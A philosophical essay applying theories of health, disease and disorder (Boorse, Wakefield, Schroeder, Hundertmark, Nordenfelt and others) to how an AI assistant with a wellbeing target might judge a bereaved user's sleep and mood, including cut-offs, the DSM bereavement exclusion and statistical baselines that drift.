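According to one philosophical argument, Boorse's theory can't be defended against Kingma's objection by giving an algorithm enough data to find the comparison groups instead of having a developer choose them. The argument differs for the two main kinds of machine learning.

In supervised learning, people label a set of examples, and the system learns which features go with which label. To learn what separates healthy sleepers from unhealthy ones, it needs records already labelled "healthy" or "unhealthy". Whoever labels them must already have a standard of health, which is what the system was supposed to provide. Kingma found the same circularity in Boorse's account, and more data will not remove it. The developer could include every available fact about each person, or select features at random to avoid deciding that age matters and hair colour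 doesn't. Somebody would still have to choose which records to collect and how to label them.

Unsupervised learning sorts people into clusters with similar data, without using labels. Suppose it sorts millions of sleep records and finds clusters of night-shift workers, parents of newborns, heavy drinkers and the recently bereaved. Each pattern may be real, but the output doesn't show which ones excuse short sleep and which are themselves the problem. A person has to decide that the parents have a reason to be tired and the drinkers have something wrong with them. The clusters also reflect any gaps in the data. Some systems that detect skin cancer are less accurate on dark skin, probably because their makers trained them on too few images of it. A cluster of "normal sleepers" drawn entirely from people who can afford a sleep-tracking watch would have a similar fault.

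The same difficulty arises in a more modest system that judges when snoring is unhealthy. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* notes that statistics can establish how much snoring is usual but not the level at which it becomes a risk. Young adults seem to be a fair comparison group and people with obesity, who snore more, do not, but this difference doesn't seem to rest on any empirical fact. The paper proposes that developers document how concepts like these influence their engineering decisions.

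These arguments show that an algorithm can't choose the classes without relying on someone's values, but it could still help. Once a developer has said what the comparison is for, machine learning may well find a better class than one based on age and sex. For example, if the aim is to identify mourners whose sleep will not recover within a year, a system could learn from past records which earlier mourners a new user most resembles, though people would still have chosen the outcome and the one-year period.

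### Where to draw the line

Even after people agree on the comparison group, they still have to choose a cut-off. Peter Schwartz called this the line-drawing problem in 2007, and Boorse had already conceded that the exact line between normal and pathological function is arbitrary. Boorse doesn't think this matters much, because most diseases involve a deficit by any reasonable standard. That is fair for a broken leg, but a wellbeing target mostly deals with things like sleep, mood and company, where people are spread along a continuum and many will be close to any line.

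Schwartz's conclusion is a bigger problem for Boorse than a vague cut-off would be. Some diseases are common, and some rare conditions involve worse function than normal but are not diseases, so rarity can't determine the cut-off. As Hausman summarises the argument, the cut-off appears to depend on how bad the effects of the reduced function are, and that looks like a value judgment.

In *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, Schramme (2021) tries to find a cut-off in biology. He thinks Boorse should have asked whether a part is effective rather than how efficient it is, which is always a matter of degree. On his account, a part works normally if it achieves the effect that the next system up needs from it. For example, a resting adult needs the heart to pump about five litres of blood a minute. A heart that can't keep the other organs going is dysfunctional,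 no matter how many other hearts are equally weak. Statistics are then only evidence of where the cut-off lies.

This improves on a percentile because it gives a reason for the cut-off. For the bereaved woman, the question would be whether 4.8 hours of sleep is enough to maintain her attention, memory and immune defences, and other women's sleep would matter only as evidence. But those functions also come in degrees. Schramme grants that someone must first decide whether the heart is to support an organism at rest or one that is running, and he leaves that decision to the researcher's interests. An assistant would have to decide whether the woman needs enough attention to write a letter or enough to drive a lorry.

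Schramme also allows a second, more lenient threshold for clinical purposes. Any short-sightedness may be a biological dysfunction, since the eye fails to form a sharp image, but doctors can ignore a mild case that bothers nobody. Human interests can therefore remove conditions from the list of diseases but cannot add any. A developer who adopted this structure would have some protection against medicalising everything users dislike, but would have to find a dysfunction before the target applied.

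### Risk factors that became diseases

Medicine has moved some of its cut-offs, with large effects on how many people count as having a disease. The clearest example in Boorse (2023), in *Boundaries of Disease*, is high blood pressure. When the diagnostic threshold fell from 160/100 to 140/90, the number of Americans with the condition rose from 38.7 million to 52.2 million. About 13.5 million people acquired a disease without any change in their blood pressure. Lowering the threshold for total cholesterol from 240 to 200 added 42.6 million cases of high cholesterol, an increase of 86%.

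Medical authorities usually set these thresholds by looking at the risk of later illness, but that risk often rises smoothly, with no step to mark a cut-off. A 2003 American report on hypertension found that deaths from heart disease and stroke increase steadily from blood pressures as low as 115/75, which it classed as normal. Committees therefore consider other factors, such as whether treatment works and what it costs. The World Health Organization considered a lower threshold for mildly raised blood sugar but decided against it after weighing the effect on prevalence, which in the United States would have risen from 9.5% to 28.5%.

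Boorse accepts treating people to prevent disease, but he argues that a risk of disease is not itself a disease, just as a risk of fire is not a fire. If a condition counted as a disease only where somebody could afford to treat it, a government could eliminate all disease by ending health funding. He concludes that categories such as hypertension, as doctors currently define them, are at best categories of justified treatment. He also worries that telling three-quarters of a population they are diseased may harm them psychologically, and that patients may stop listening.

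A developer could make the same mistake by having an assistant tell users that their sleep is "abnormal" when the evidence shows only that short sleepers have a higher risk of some later illness. An honest assistant would tell them about the risk. The point about cost also applies to AI, where it is more worrying. If a threshold should be set where treatment is worth its price, it will move as treatment gets cheaper, and an assistant's advice costs almost nothing to produce. A developer who counted only that cost could justify advising nearly every user about nearly everything. The larger burden falls on users, who have to read the advice and may worry about it.

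### Doing without a cut-off

Some philosophers think the cut-off between health and pathology matters less than the debate about it suggests. Hausman argues that the basic notion is functional efficiency. On his definition, one set of capacities is more efficient than another if it makes the system more likely to achieve its goal. If Peter's bad hip lets him walk for miles and George's stops him after two blocks, Peter's hip is healthier. Physiologists can establish this without deciding whether either hip is pathological.

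Hausman admits that practical questions still need cut-offs, such as who should get disability payments or who sees well enough to drive. But different questions can have different cut-offs. This suits an assistant better than a single cut-off for "healthy sleep", since someone may have slept too little to drive but enough to write a letter. The drawback is that the developer must write and defend a cut-off for each kind of decision, and the scale of efficiency doesn't include any.

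Schroeder, in *Rethinking health*, proposes that "healthier than" is more basic than "healthy", just as "taller than" is more basic than "tall". He imagines Alys, a medieval farmer who eats better than her neighbours, and Allie, a factory worker today who gets more iron than Alys did but less than her colleagues. It seems right that Alys was healthy, that Allie is unhealthy, and that Allie is healthier than Alys. These judgments seem contradictory only if "healthy" is the more basic notion. Similarly, we can say without contradiction that Usain Bolt is fast, that Amtrak trains are slow, and that the trains are faster than Bolt. On this account, one person is healthier than another in some respect if she functions better in that respect, given the goals of survival and reproduction. "Healthy" then means healthier than enough people in the speaker's comparison group.

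The comparative approach avoids a perverse implication of Boorse's original definition, that one could make a sick person healthy by giving everyone else the same problem. It would also let an assistant compare the bereaved woman's sleep now with her sleep a year ago. If it functions worse now, that is true whichever reference class the developer prefers.

Schroeder accepts that if low function counts as poor health, high function must count as better health, so an Olympic champion is in one respect healthier than the runners she beats. The difference between treatment and enhancement then becomes a matter of degree. Almost everybody could sleep, eat or concentrate a little better, so an AI system instructed only to make users healthier would always have a reason to interrupt them. Schroeder also compares health in only one respect at a time, because he doubts that there is a fact about whether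 a broken leg is healthier than pneumonia. His theory therefore gives no overall verdict on an assistant that improves the woman's sleep by cutting short her evenings with her sister.

In a related proposal, which Boorse discusses, Vickers, Basch and Kattan would replace the diagnosis of conditions such as hypertension with an individual estimate of risk, and let patients weigh it by their own values. An assistant could easily give such estimates, and this avoids telling people they are ill. But somebody still has to decide when the assistant should volunteer an estimate, and a person who asked for help with a letter may not want to hear her risk of heart disease.

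Germund Hesslow made the most radical of these arguments in 1993. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that the concept of disease is irrelevant to most clinical decisions, because what matters is how to improve the patient's condition. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a sleeping pill needs to know what the pill will do, but gains little from knowing whether the insomnia is a disease.

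This is convincing in a clinic, where the patient has usually come for help, but the bereaved woman has asked her assistant only about a bank account. The concept of disease might have helped here as a rule about which problems are serious enough to raise uninvited. Without it, the developer has to weigh benefits against intrusion directly. Let *p* be the chance that a remark about sleep helps her, *B* the benefit if it does, and *c* the harm of bothering her if it doesn't. The remark is worth making when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*B* + *c*). If the benefit is 5 units and the harm is 1, the chance must exceed 1/6, or about 17%. If such remarks help one user in ten, the assistant should therefore not raise the subject. A developer who thought the intrusion only half as harmful would get a threshold of about 9%, and the assistant should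 then make the remark.

So there is still a cut-off even when nobody mentions disease. It is better in some ways, because the numbers that set it are openly about what helps and what annoys people. But two auditors could not check the values of *B* and *c* the way they could check a mean and a standard deviation.

### When the system moves its own baseline

A statistical baseline has a further weakness if the system that uses it is popular enough to change the population. A widely used assistant could do this, though that is an inference from the arithmetic and not an observed effect. Suppose women in the reference class sleep twenty minutes less because of evening conversations with an assistant, and the developer recalculates the norm every year from current data. The cut-off would fall along with the mean, so a developer who monitored only the share of abnormal sleepers would see no harm.

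The opposite can also happen. Suppose the assistant gives good advice, and the class comes to sleep 7.6 hours on average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The cut-off rises from 5.0 to 7.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 6.0 hours. A woman who has always slept 5.9 hours and felt fine was comfortably within the normal range, but the system now classifies her as abnormal because other people sleep longer. If it then advises her and others like her to sleep longer, and they do, the cut-off may rise again.

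Comparing users only with other users would make a downward drift in wellbeing harder to notice. If everyone in the comparison group talks to the assistant late at night, lost sleep is typical of the group, just as liver damage would be typical of a group of heavy drinkers. A developer could detect the drift by comparing users with people who don't use the product, although if the product is very popular, non-users may be hard to find and unusual in other ways.

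Boorse has a partial defence. He thinks the reference class should cover a long stretch of the species' history, so that a change within one generation cannot redefine normal function. He accepts the considerable consequences. According to figures he takes from Law and Wald, the typical systolic blood pressure at age 60 is 145 in Western societies today and was probably about 110 in prehistoric ones, and fewer than 1% of people in the West now fall below the prehistoric average. By that standard nearly everyone has something wrong with them, so an assistant that acted on it would give almost everyone advice.

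A developer could instead freeze the baseline at the last survey before the product's release, so that the system's effects on users would no longer shift the norm used to measure them. By Schroeder's comparison, users who sleep worse than the people in that survey are worse off in that respect, whatever share of them falls below a cut-off. But a frozen baseline also includes any problems that existed at the time of the survey. If phones had already reduced people's sleep by an hour, that loss would be part of the standard, and choosing an earlier survey would require a judgment about which year's sleep was good enough to use.

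## Adding a test of harm to a test of dysfunction

A frozen survey keeps an AI system from shifting its own baseline, but the developer still has to defend the choice of survey. Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis, set out in 1992, needs no survey because it takes the standard of normal function from natural selection. Wakefield adds a separate test of whether a failure of function does harm. If a whole population starts sleeping less, a statistical cut-off falls with the mean, but whatever natural selection shaped sleep to do stays the same.

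### Two tests and four combinations

On Wakefield's analysis, a condition is a disorder only if it passes both of these tests:

1. Dysfunction: some mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection designed it to do. "Designed" is shorthand for the fact that ancestors whose mechanism had this effect left more descendants. Wakefield regards this as a factual question.
2. Harm: the failure makes the person worse off by the standards of her culture. This is a value judgment.

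The failure must also cause the harm. A man with a harmless birthmark and large debts doesn't have a disorder, because the birthmark did not cause the debts.

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, quote Wakefield's treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder. Fear during an attack is a mechanism doing its job. Wakefield infers a dysfunction when the person's coping mechanisms have not restored her balance months or years after the danger has gone. The two tests allow four combinations, and only one of them is a disorder:

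| | The condition harms the person | The condition does not harm the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A mechanism has failed** | Disorder: severe fear that persists for years after the danger | No disorder: a tiny red dot where a capillary grew the wrong way |
| **No mechanism has failed** | No disorder: poverty, and perhaps ordinary grief | No disorder: left-handedness |

Boorse's theory, which defines function as a typical contribution to survival and reproduction, uses only the rows of this table. It counts everything in the top row as pathological, including the red dot. A theory based only on harm would use only the columns, and would count poverty as a disease. Boorse has granted that a theory that requires dysfunction has nearly all the practical benefits of his own, including protection against diagnoses based only on disapproval.

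### Grief and the bereavement exclusion

Grief hurts, so it passes the test of harm. It may not pass the test of dysfunction, because sadness after a loss may be part of how a healthy mind works. In *The Loss of Sadness* (2007), Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz distinguish normal sadness, which circumstances bring on, from reactions that come from an internal dysfunction.

American psychiatry used to have a rule along these lines. *Toward psychiatry as a 'human' science of mind* explains that to diagnose major depression, a doctor must find at least five of nine symptoms on most days for two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The other seven symptoms are changes in appetite or weight, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowness, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death. DSM-III, the third edition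 of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, introduced an exception for people in mourning, and DSM-IV (1994) kept one. Under DSM-IV, a doctor was not to diagnose depression after a death if the symptoms had lasted less than two months and did not include certain severe signs, such as suicidal thoughts, a preoccupation with worthlessness or marked trouble functioning. Gilman, Breslau and colleagues connect this "bereavement exclusion" with the manual's general rule that an expectable, culturally accepted response to a loss is not a disorder.

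The bereaved woman has mentioned two of the nine symptoms, low mood and short sleep. If the assistant asked, she might add that she is exhausted, has no appetite and can't concentrate on the bank's letter, which would make five. Under DSM-IV, her doctor would have waited, but DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion in 2013, so her doctor could now diagnose major depression two weeks after the symptoms began.

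Paula Clayton's studies of more than 200 widows and widowers were much of the reason for the exclusion. Lamb, Pies and Zisook, who argued for removing it, report that 35% of them met the criteria for depression one month after the death. A third of those, or about 12% of the whole group, stayed depressed for at least a year. Most of the episodes were fairly mild and faded without treatment, and Clayton warned against over-diagnosis. Her figures are awkward for both sides, because the majority who would recover and the sizeable minority who would not had met the same criteria at one month.

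Wakefield published his main study of the question in 2007 with Mark Schmitz, Michael First and Horwitz. They used the National Comorbidity Survey's interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They compared 157 respondents whose depressive episode had followed a death with 710 whose episode had followed some other loss. They divided each group into "uncomplicated" episodes, which were fairly brief and lacked the severe signs, and "complicated" ones. They compared the episodes on nine indicators of disorder, including the number of symptoms, suicide attempts, recurrence and use of services. Uncomplicated episodes after a death closely resembled uncomplicated episodes after other losses, and complicated episodes were more severe whatever had triggered them. Wakefield and his colleagues concluded that the exclusion was too narrow. Psychiatric Times' *Depressive Symptoms After Loss* (2009)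 describes their proposal to extend it to uncomplicated reactions to romantic breakups, job loss and serious medical diagnoses.

*Drs. Kendler and Zisook Reply* doubted that the difference between complicated and uncomplicated cases was informative. The doubt is reasonable because the definition of "complicated" already includes suicidal thoughts and longer duration, so those cases were bound to look worse on some of the indicators. The comparison between deaths and other losses doesn't have this flaw, but it shows only that the two kinds of reaction are alike. Both could be normal, or both could be disorders. Wakefield's team conceded that their results alone could not settle the matter.

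The psychiatrists who wanted to remove the exclusion also started from the similarity. According to Psychiatric News' *APA Responds to N.Y. Times Article on Proposed DSM Change* (2012), the group revising the criteria held that depression after a death has the same symptoms and response to treatment as other depression. Since nearly all depression follows some misfortune, they saw little sense in making an exception for one kind. According to Discover's *Depressed or Bereaved? (Part 2)*, Kenneth Kendler called such an exception "not logically defensible". Wakefield replied that he had long made the same point. Consistency requires treating all losses alike, but a manual can do that either by excluding brief reactions to every loss or by excluding none.

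Supporters of removal also argued that the exclusion might leave some patients without care. Pies notes that bereavement doesn't "immunize" anyone against major depression and often brings it on. He also rejects the headlines that accused psychiatrists of turning grief into a mental disorder, because DSM-5 still requires the full set of symptoms. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* reports that Wakefield and First re-examined the studies behind the proposal in 2012 and found no scientific support for diagnosing depression after two weeks of grief. Wakefield still objected after the removal, warning in New England Psychologist's *Jury’s still out on omission of bereavement exclusion* that mistaken diagnoses bring stigma and needless antidepressants, which can dull good feelings as well as bad ones and be hard to stop.

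By Wakefield's own analysis, the crucial question is whether a mechanism has failed, and most of this evidence can't settle that. Similar symptoms and a similar response to treatment don't show that a mechanism has failed. A woman who has just run for a bus and a woman with an overactive thyroid both have racing hearts, and the same drug would slow both, but only the second has something wrong with her. Mild symptoms don't show that a mechanism is working either, because a mechanism has failed even in mild asthma.

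An assistant needn't wait for psychiatrists to agree, because they disagree only about the milder cases. Even under DSM-IV, a doctor could diagnose depression in a newly bereaved person who had enough symptoms and was thinking of suicide. An assistant should therefore respond to suicidal thoughts in the first week of mourning as urgently as at any other time. For a woman who is sad and sleeping badly, the developer has reason to share both sides' worries. The assistant might lead her to think she is ill when she is only grieving, or might reassure her so much that she doesn't see a doctor when she needs one.

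In 2022, the American Psychiatric Association added a diagnosis for grief, prolonged grief disorder. For an adult, the death must have occurred at least a year earlier. The person must still long intensely for the dead person or be preoccupied with them, and the reaction must clearly exceed the norms of their culture or religion. Grief that lasts this long is indirect evidence that a mechanism has failed to recover. The cultural condition differs from Wakefield's test of harm because grief can be entirely within those norms and still make someone's life much worse.

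Estimates of how many people have the condition depend heavily on the sample and the questionnaire. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the Depressive and Anxious Avoidance* reports a German survey in which 45 of 1,371 bereaved people (3.3%) met the criteria of an established questionnaire. *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Psychiatric Conditions Among Bereaved Adults* covers 1,529 bereaved people, most of whom had lost someone in a traumatic way. Only 1.7% screened positive for prolonged grief alone, while 11.8% screened positive for prolonged grief, depression and post-traumatic stress together. Screening overstates how many people a clinician would diagnose, but the overlap suggests that a system that looks only for grief disorder would often miss part of the problem.

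### When evolution gives no clear answer

To judge whether the bereaved woman's sadness has failed to perform its function, we need to know what that function is, and biologists have no fossil record of sadness to consult. Lilienfeld and Marino see a problem with each of two ways to define the response that evolution designed. If it is whatever most people do, Wakefield's test has the same problems as a statistical norm. If it is whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, there may be no single right level, because natural selection nearly always leaves variation and the best response differs between individuals.

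Wakefield holds that the trouble is how psychiatrists measure disorder, not the concept itself. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014), he compares "disorder" with "water", a word people used competently long before chemists discovered H₂O. Likewise, centuries before Darwin, doctors could tell that a blind eye had failed. This is convincing for eyes, whose function is obvious, but much less so for sorrow, loneliness or ambition, which an AI system with a wellbeing target would mostly deal with. A judgment about dysfunction would also be harder for an auditor to check than a mean, since nobody can rerun the conditions in which human sleep evolved.

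Some abilities may have no evolved function at all. Lilienfeld and Marino point to arithmetic and music, which are probably by-products of other abilities that natural selection favoured. Neurologists nevertheless recognise acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, and amusia, the loss of musical ability, as disorders. If nothing evolved to do sums, it seems that nothing has failed when a person can't do them. Lilienfeld and Marino consider three ways out for Wakefield:

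- He could count functions that a system has acquired since it evolved. But religious belief may be a by-product too, so an atheist whom his neighbours persecuted would then have a disorder.
- He could say that the brain areas behind arithmetic did evolve. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that these areas did not evolve to do arithmetic.
- He could say that such by-products have since become useful for reproduction. That is hard to believe of every one of them, and it would be difficult to prove.

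The appeal to brain areas seems stronger than Lilienfeld and Marino allow. Wakefield's analysis requires that a mechanism fail and that the failure cause harm, but the harm doesn't have to be the loss of what the mechanism evolved to do. If a stroke destroys tissue that evolved for reasoning about order and quantity, a mechanism has failed, and losing arithmetic is part of the resulting harm. This defense wouldn't cover someone who lost only arithmetic and kept every evolved ability. Reading raises the same problem, which matters for software that people use mainly by reading. An assistant should adapt to a dyslexic user whether or not anyone identifies an evolved mechanism that has failed in her.

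Another objection is that many symptoms are evolved defences. Fever and coughing help the body fight influenza, so a person with influenza might seem to have a disease without a dysfunction. Wakefield and Boorse both answer that the virus has taken over and damaged the person's cells, and that this dysfunction sets off the defences. The answer works because doctors can find the virus, but nobody has found anything comparable behind most low moods.

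Lilienfeld and Marino conclude that "disorder" has no precise definition. They call it a Roschian concept, after Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist who studied categories with typical members and unclear boundaries. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and depression with delusions may be a more typical disorder than three weeks of low mood after a funeral. If they are right, a developer should expect the two tests to sort typical cases well and leave some others undecided.

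### Harm by the standards of an unjust society

Wakefield's second test relies on a culture's values, and cultures can be wrong. The best-known case is the American Psychiatric Association's decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist most closely involved, never decided whether some forms of homosexuality involve a dysfunction. He argued that homosexuality did no harm by the standards society was coming to accept, which held that sexual relationships are more for mutual love and satisfaction than for having children. Wakefield thinks his analysis explains why this argument was coherent, since a condition that fails the test of harm isn't a disorder even if it involves a dysfunction.

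The same reasoning would have given gay people little protection in a society that condemned them. Wakefield has two safeguards against this. Disapproval alone can't create a disorder, because a mechanism must also have failed. When he presents Spitzer's case, he also sets aside harm that comes only from social oppression. The second safeguard is sensible, but it requires judging a culture by a standard other than its own, since a society that persecutes people seldom calls this oppression. A developer who wrote "harm by local standards" into a target would need a similar exception and would have to decide when it applied.

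### Wakefield and Boorse on harmless dysfunctions

Wakefield and Boorse have argued about the case in the top right of the table, where a mechanism has failed but nobody is worse off. Lennart Nordenfelt objected that, on Boorse's theory, one dead cell would be enough to make a person unhealthy. Boorse accepted a version of this, since he already held that everyone has some pathology, a dead cell being a trivial example. Wakefield replies that this confuses pathology in a part with a disorder of the person. Pathologists who examine semen routinely see some sperm with defective tails, but they report that the man is healthy if too few are defective to affect fertility.

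Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, denies that medicine recognises any such distinction. In his view, if there is a disease in your lung, you have a lung disease and so are not completely healthy. Athlete's foot is a disease of the person even when it causes no symptoms, because the person has it, not the foot. He thinks it makes sense to assess the whole ejaculate rather than each sperm, because some 300 million sperm can't all be ready to fertilise the same egg.

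They also disagree about particular cases. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a New York cook who carried typhoid bacteria, apparently without ever falling ill. She infected many people, several of whom died. Wakefield regards her as a clear case of dysfunction without disorder. Doctors and newspapers called her a healthy carrier, and the World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-10, lists carriers under factors that influence health rather than under diseases. Doctors tried hard to cure her condition, so it can't have seemed too trivial to name. Wakefield also concludes from her case that the harm must fall on the person who has the dysfunction, since the deaths she caused did not make her ill.

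Boorse thinks Wakefield reads too much into these sources. The doctors said that Mallon did not have typhoid fever, which leaves open whether carrying the bacteria was a different disease. The ICD-10 chapter that lists carriers also lists missing limbs, and nobody would call a man without arms or legs perfectly healthy. Mallon's death certificate listed her years as a carrier as a contributory cause of death, so the infection may have harmed her. Boorse is also less sure than Wakefield that she had a dysfunction. Bacteria that disable immune cells clearly do damage, but bacteria living on a gallstone may not. He considers HIV infection before any symptoms an early phase of a disease, and thinks ICD-10 put it in the wrong place. He cites a 1998 decision in which the US Supreme Court called HIV infection a physiological disorder from the moment it occurs.

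Situs inversus totalis is a complete mirror-image reversal of the organs in the chest and abdomen. People who have it without other defects generally live a normal lifespan. Wakefield infers that a mechanism has failed, because the tiny moving hairs that normally set the embryo's left and right did not do so in the usual way. Since no harm follows, he says there is no disorder. Boorse answers that there was no dysfunction either. If reversed organs never reduced anyone's survival or reproduction, natural selection had no reason to favour the usual arrangement, so producing it isn't a function on Wakefield's theory or Boorse's. If reversal was a disadvantage only in the distant past, Wakefield has to say that the hairs still have a function that benefits nobody today. This seems to be Boorse's best argument in the exchange, because it uses Wakefield's own example against his account of function.

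Boorse's own counterexamples are five skin conditions, including common warts and the small red dots called cherry angiomas. Medical reference books describe all five as harmless, and ICD-10 lists them in chapters with "diseases" in the title. Wakefield had argued that doctors who call a disorder "benign" usually mean that it has a better outlook than similar conditions, as when they call lower back pain benign even though it hurts. That explains many uses of "benign", but not these five cases, where the books say "harmless". Wakefield, who has a cherry angioma himself, insists that nobody would seriously consider it a medical disorder. Most patients would probably agree with him, although most dermatology textbooks would probably support Boorse's view that it is one.

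The more important disagreement is about diseases that have not yet caused any symptoms. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys more than 90% of the insulin-producing cells before the typical signs appear. For many people, the first sign of heart disease is a fatal heart attack. Boorse says that no doctor would call such a person perfectly healthy a moment before death, but that Wakefield must, given his test of harm. Wakefield could reply that the disease was already harmful because it endangered the person's life. But he says that genetic mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer are not disorders because a risk is not a direct harm, so he would have to explain why clogged arteries are different.

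Boorse suggests starting with a value-free concept of disease and adding conditions to suit the purpose, such as "harmful disease" or "disease that insurance should cover". An assistant built this way could use a test of harm to decide what to mention, without anyone settling whether a wart is a disorder. The example of diabetes shows that the test has to include future harm. A system that considered only how a user feels today would ignore a dangerous pattern in her blood sugar until it made her ill.

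### The Blueprint View

In *What Health Is*, Hundertmark (2026) keeps Wakefield's idea of evolved function but drops the test of harm. On his Blueprint View, a completely healthy organism can do everything it could do in its "design state", and at least as well. An organism is in its design state when every trait that can work well or badly is in full working order. Hundertmark compares this to a new coffee machine whose switch, heating element and jug all do their jobs.

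To apply the definition, one keeps the person's surroundings as they are, imagines all her faulty parts repaired, and asks what she could then do that she can't do now. A man with a broken leg would be able to walk, so his health is impaired. An introvert would still be shy at parties, and an Argentinian who never studied Mandarin still couldn't speak it, so neither has a health problem. Because the definition compares a person with a repaired version of herself, there is no need to find a reference class.

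A part can fall short of full working order in several ways. A heart may pump unreliably, or pump reliably but use several times the normal energy. A pineal gland, which releases the hormone melatonin in response to darkness, may release it all day. Hundertmark judges each case against the whole pattern of behaviour for which natural selection favoured the part, including the absence of serious side effects.

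The view accounts for hidden disease better than Wakefield's does. A symptomless tumour already makes a person less likely to carry out long-term plans, such as seeing her children grow up, and Hundertmark counts a less reliable ability as a reduced one. He also suggests that sadness, exhaustion and loss of pleasure may be functional reactions to a serious loss, while insomnia and suicidal thoughts may be side effects that involve dysfunction. If so, the bereaved woman needs company and time for her low mood, but her 4.8 hours of sleep could be a health problem even during normal grief. He offers this only as a possibility, and nobody has shown where functional reactions end and dysfunction begins.

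Hundertmark's definition, like Boorse's theory, implies that a woman on the contraceptive pill is not completely healthy. He therefore adds a practical concept of health, which covers only those design-state abilities that are important to the person. Under this concept, taking the pill doesn't make a woman less healthy, and many deaf people count as healthy too. So a developer who uses the Blueprint View still has to make value judgments, but when deciding what to do rather than when defining health, much as Boorse does with illness.

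The standard is also hard to apply to minds. Hundertmark allows that learning, as well as natural selection, can help set a person's design, and he admits that this makes general rules about design less reliable for mental health. This raises a worry for AI developers that he doesn't discuss. If rewards can shape what counts as someone's design, an app that has trained a user to check her phone at three in the morning might also have changed the standard for judging her sleep. This may not follow, because Hundertmark leaves open which kinds of learning count, but a developer who adopted his view would have to rule it out.

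### A target that covers only disorder

Requiring both dysfunction and harm helps an AI system mainly by making it less likely to mistake an unusual user for an ill one. An assistant that applies both tests can't treat a user as ill because she is unusually quiet, lives alone by choice or sleeps on a different schedule from her neighbours. It would need evidence that something in her has failed and that she is worse off because of it. It will almost never have that evidence in a conversation about a bank letter, so it should be slow to suggest that she has a disorder.

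A developer who turned Wakefield's definition of disorder into a complete wellbeing target would make the opposite mistake. Loneliness may work like hunger, as an unpleasant signal that is working properly when it drives a person to seek company. If so, a lonely man whose mind works properly has no disorder, and an assistant that aimed only to reduce disorder would have no reason to help him. The same goes for a tenant who can't sleep because she is behind with the rent. Wakefield wouldn't object to helping either of them, because his analysis is meant to identify which problems are medical and leaves open which problems deserve attention.

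The test of dysfunction is therefore more useful for choosing a kind of help than for deciding whether to help. If the tenant's worry about money is realistic, an assistant can help her apply for a housing benefit or write to her landlord. If the worry continues for months after she has paid the debt, it makes more sense to suggest a doctor or therapist. A system that only tracked her anxiety score couldn't tell these situations apart. It might count breathing exercises as a success if they made her calmer while she was still about to lose her home.

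## Setting the standard by a person's own goals

The tenant who is behind with her rent wants to keep her home, but a test for failed mechanisms leaves out her goals. The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt's holistic theory attributes health to the whole person rather than to her organs, and defines it as her ability to reach her vital goals, the ones she needs to reach for a minimally happy life. An AI system built on this theory would judge a user by her own goals rather than by comparing her with other people or with an evolved design.

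### Nordenfelt's definition

In *Understanding the Concept of Health*, Nordenfelt (2007) starts from the Roman physician Galen's idea that healthy people are neither in pain nor hindered in daily life. By his own, more exact definition, a person is completely healthy if and only if, in standard circumstances, the state of her body and mind gives her the second-order ability to realise all her vital goals. Her vital goals are the states of affairs that are necessary, and together sufficient, for her minimal happiness in the long run.

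A second-order ability is the ability to acquire an ability, for example by training. In *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, Venkatapuram (2012) repeats Nordenfelt's example of an African farmer who moves to a Nordic country. At first she can't reach her goals there, but she isn't ill, because she can learn how. Similarly, if the bereaved woman's husband always dealt with the bank, her confusion over the letter isn't a sign of poor health as long as she could learn to manage the account.

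The phrase "standard circumstances" excludes unusual obstacles and unusual help. Svenaeus (2021) writes in *Health and Illness as Enacted Phenomena* that someone can therefore be healthy but very unhappy because of war or extreme poverty, or ill but happy because others help her get what she needs. Nordenfelt later wrote of "accepted" circumstances instead.

Svenaeus explains that a person is minimally happy when she believes she has achieved her basic vital goals, even if she doesn't feel good most of the time. She doesn't need to have chosen those goals. In his chapter of *Health, Illness and Disease* (2012), edited by Carel and Cooper, Nordenfelt says that babies and people with dementia have vital goals too, because some conditions are necessary for their long-term happiness whether or not they aim at anything. Hundertmark lists some of Nordenfelt's examples: food, a sheltered home, some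 economic security, and some pleasures of thought and movement.

Boorse defines health as the absence of disease, but Nordenfelt starts with health and defines a disease as a bodily or mental state or process that tends to reduce a person's health. On his definition, a completely healthy person can have a disease, because some diseases disappear before they affect her and others are too trivial to notice.

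He also gives ability priority over suffering in defining health. Great suffering always makes a person less able to do things, but a person can lose abilities without suffering, as someone in a coma does. An assistant that tracked only a user's mood would miss such losses. He has since become less sure of this ordering, and in a note to *A Defence of a Holistic Concept of Health* (2016), he says he is willing to give feelings a larger place in the definition of ill health because they are so conspicuous in most typical illnesses.

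Nordenfelt's main argument for the theory comes from ordinary medical visits. John goes to his doctor because stomach pain has kept him from work for a week. He knows he is ill before anyone has examined his organs. The doctor looks for a disease only to explain John's problem, and John isn't fully healthy until he can work again, which may be some time after the disease has gone. This shows that patients and doctors use a concept like Nordenfelt's, but they may also use others. Boorse could say that John's doctor also needs a value-free concept of disease to find out what is wrong.

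Nordenfelt also argues against Boorse's emphasis on survival. Someone with mild paranoia may be so alert to danger that she is more likely than most people to survive. Nordenfelt says she still has a disease, because the paranoia keeps her from a balanced life.

### Why not needs or desires?

Venkatapuram explains why Nordenfelt rejected two simpler ways to choose the goals, by biological needs or by whatever the person happens to want.

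Needs are usually needs for something else. If an assistant tells the bereaved woman that she needs eight hours of sleep, she can ask what for. If the answer is "to do your job", then the job is the real goal. If it is "to stay healthy", the definition of health is circular.

Desires can be harmful or too modest. A man may want another drink more than anything, but being able to get one doesn't make him healthy. Vital goals avoid this problem because they depend on what would make him happy in the long run, and he may be wrong about what would.

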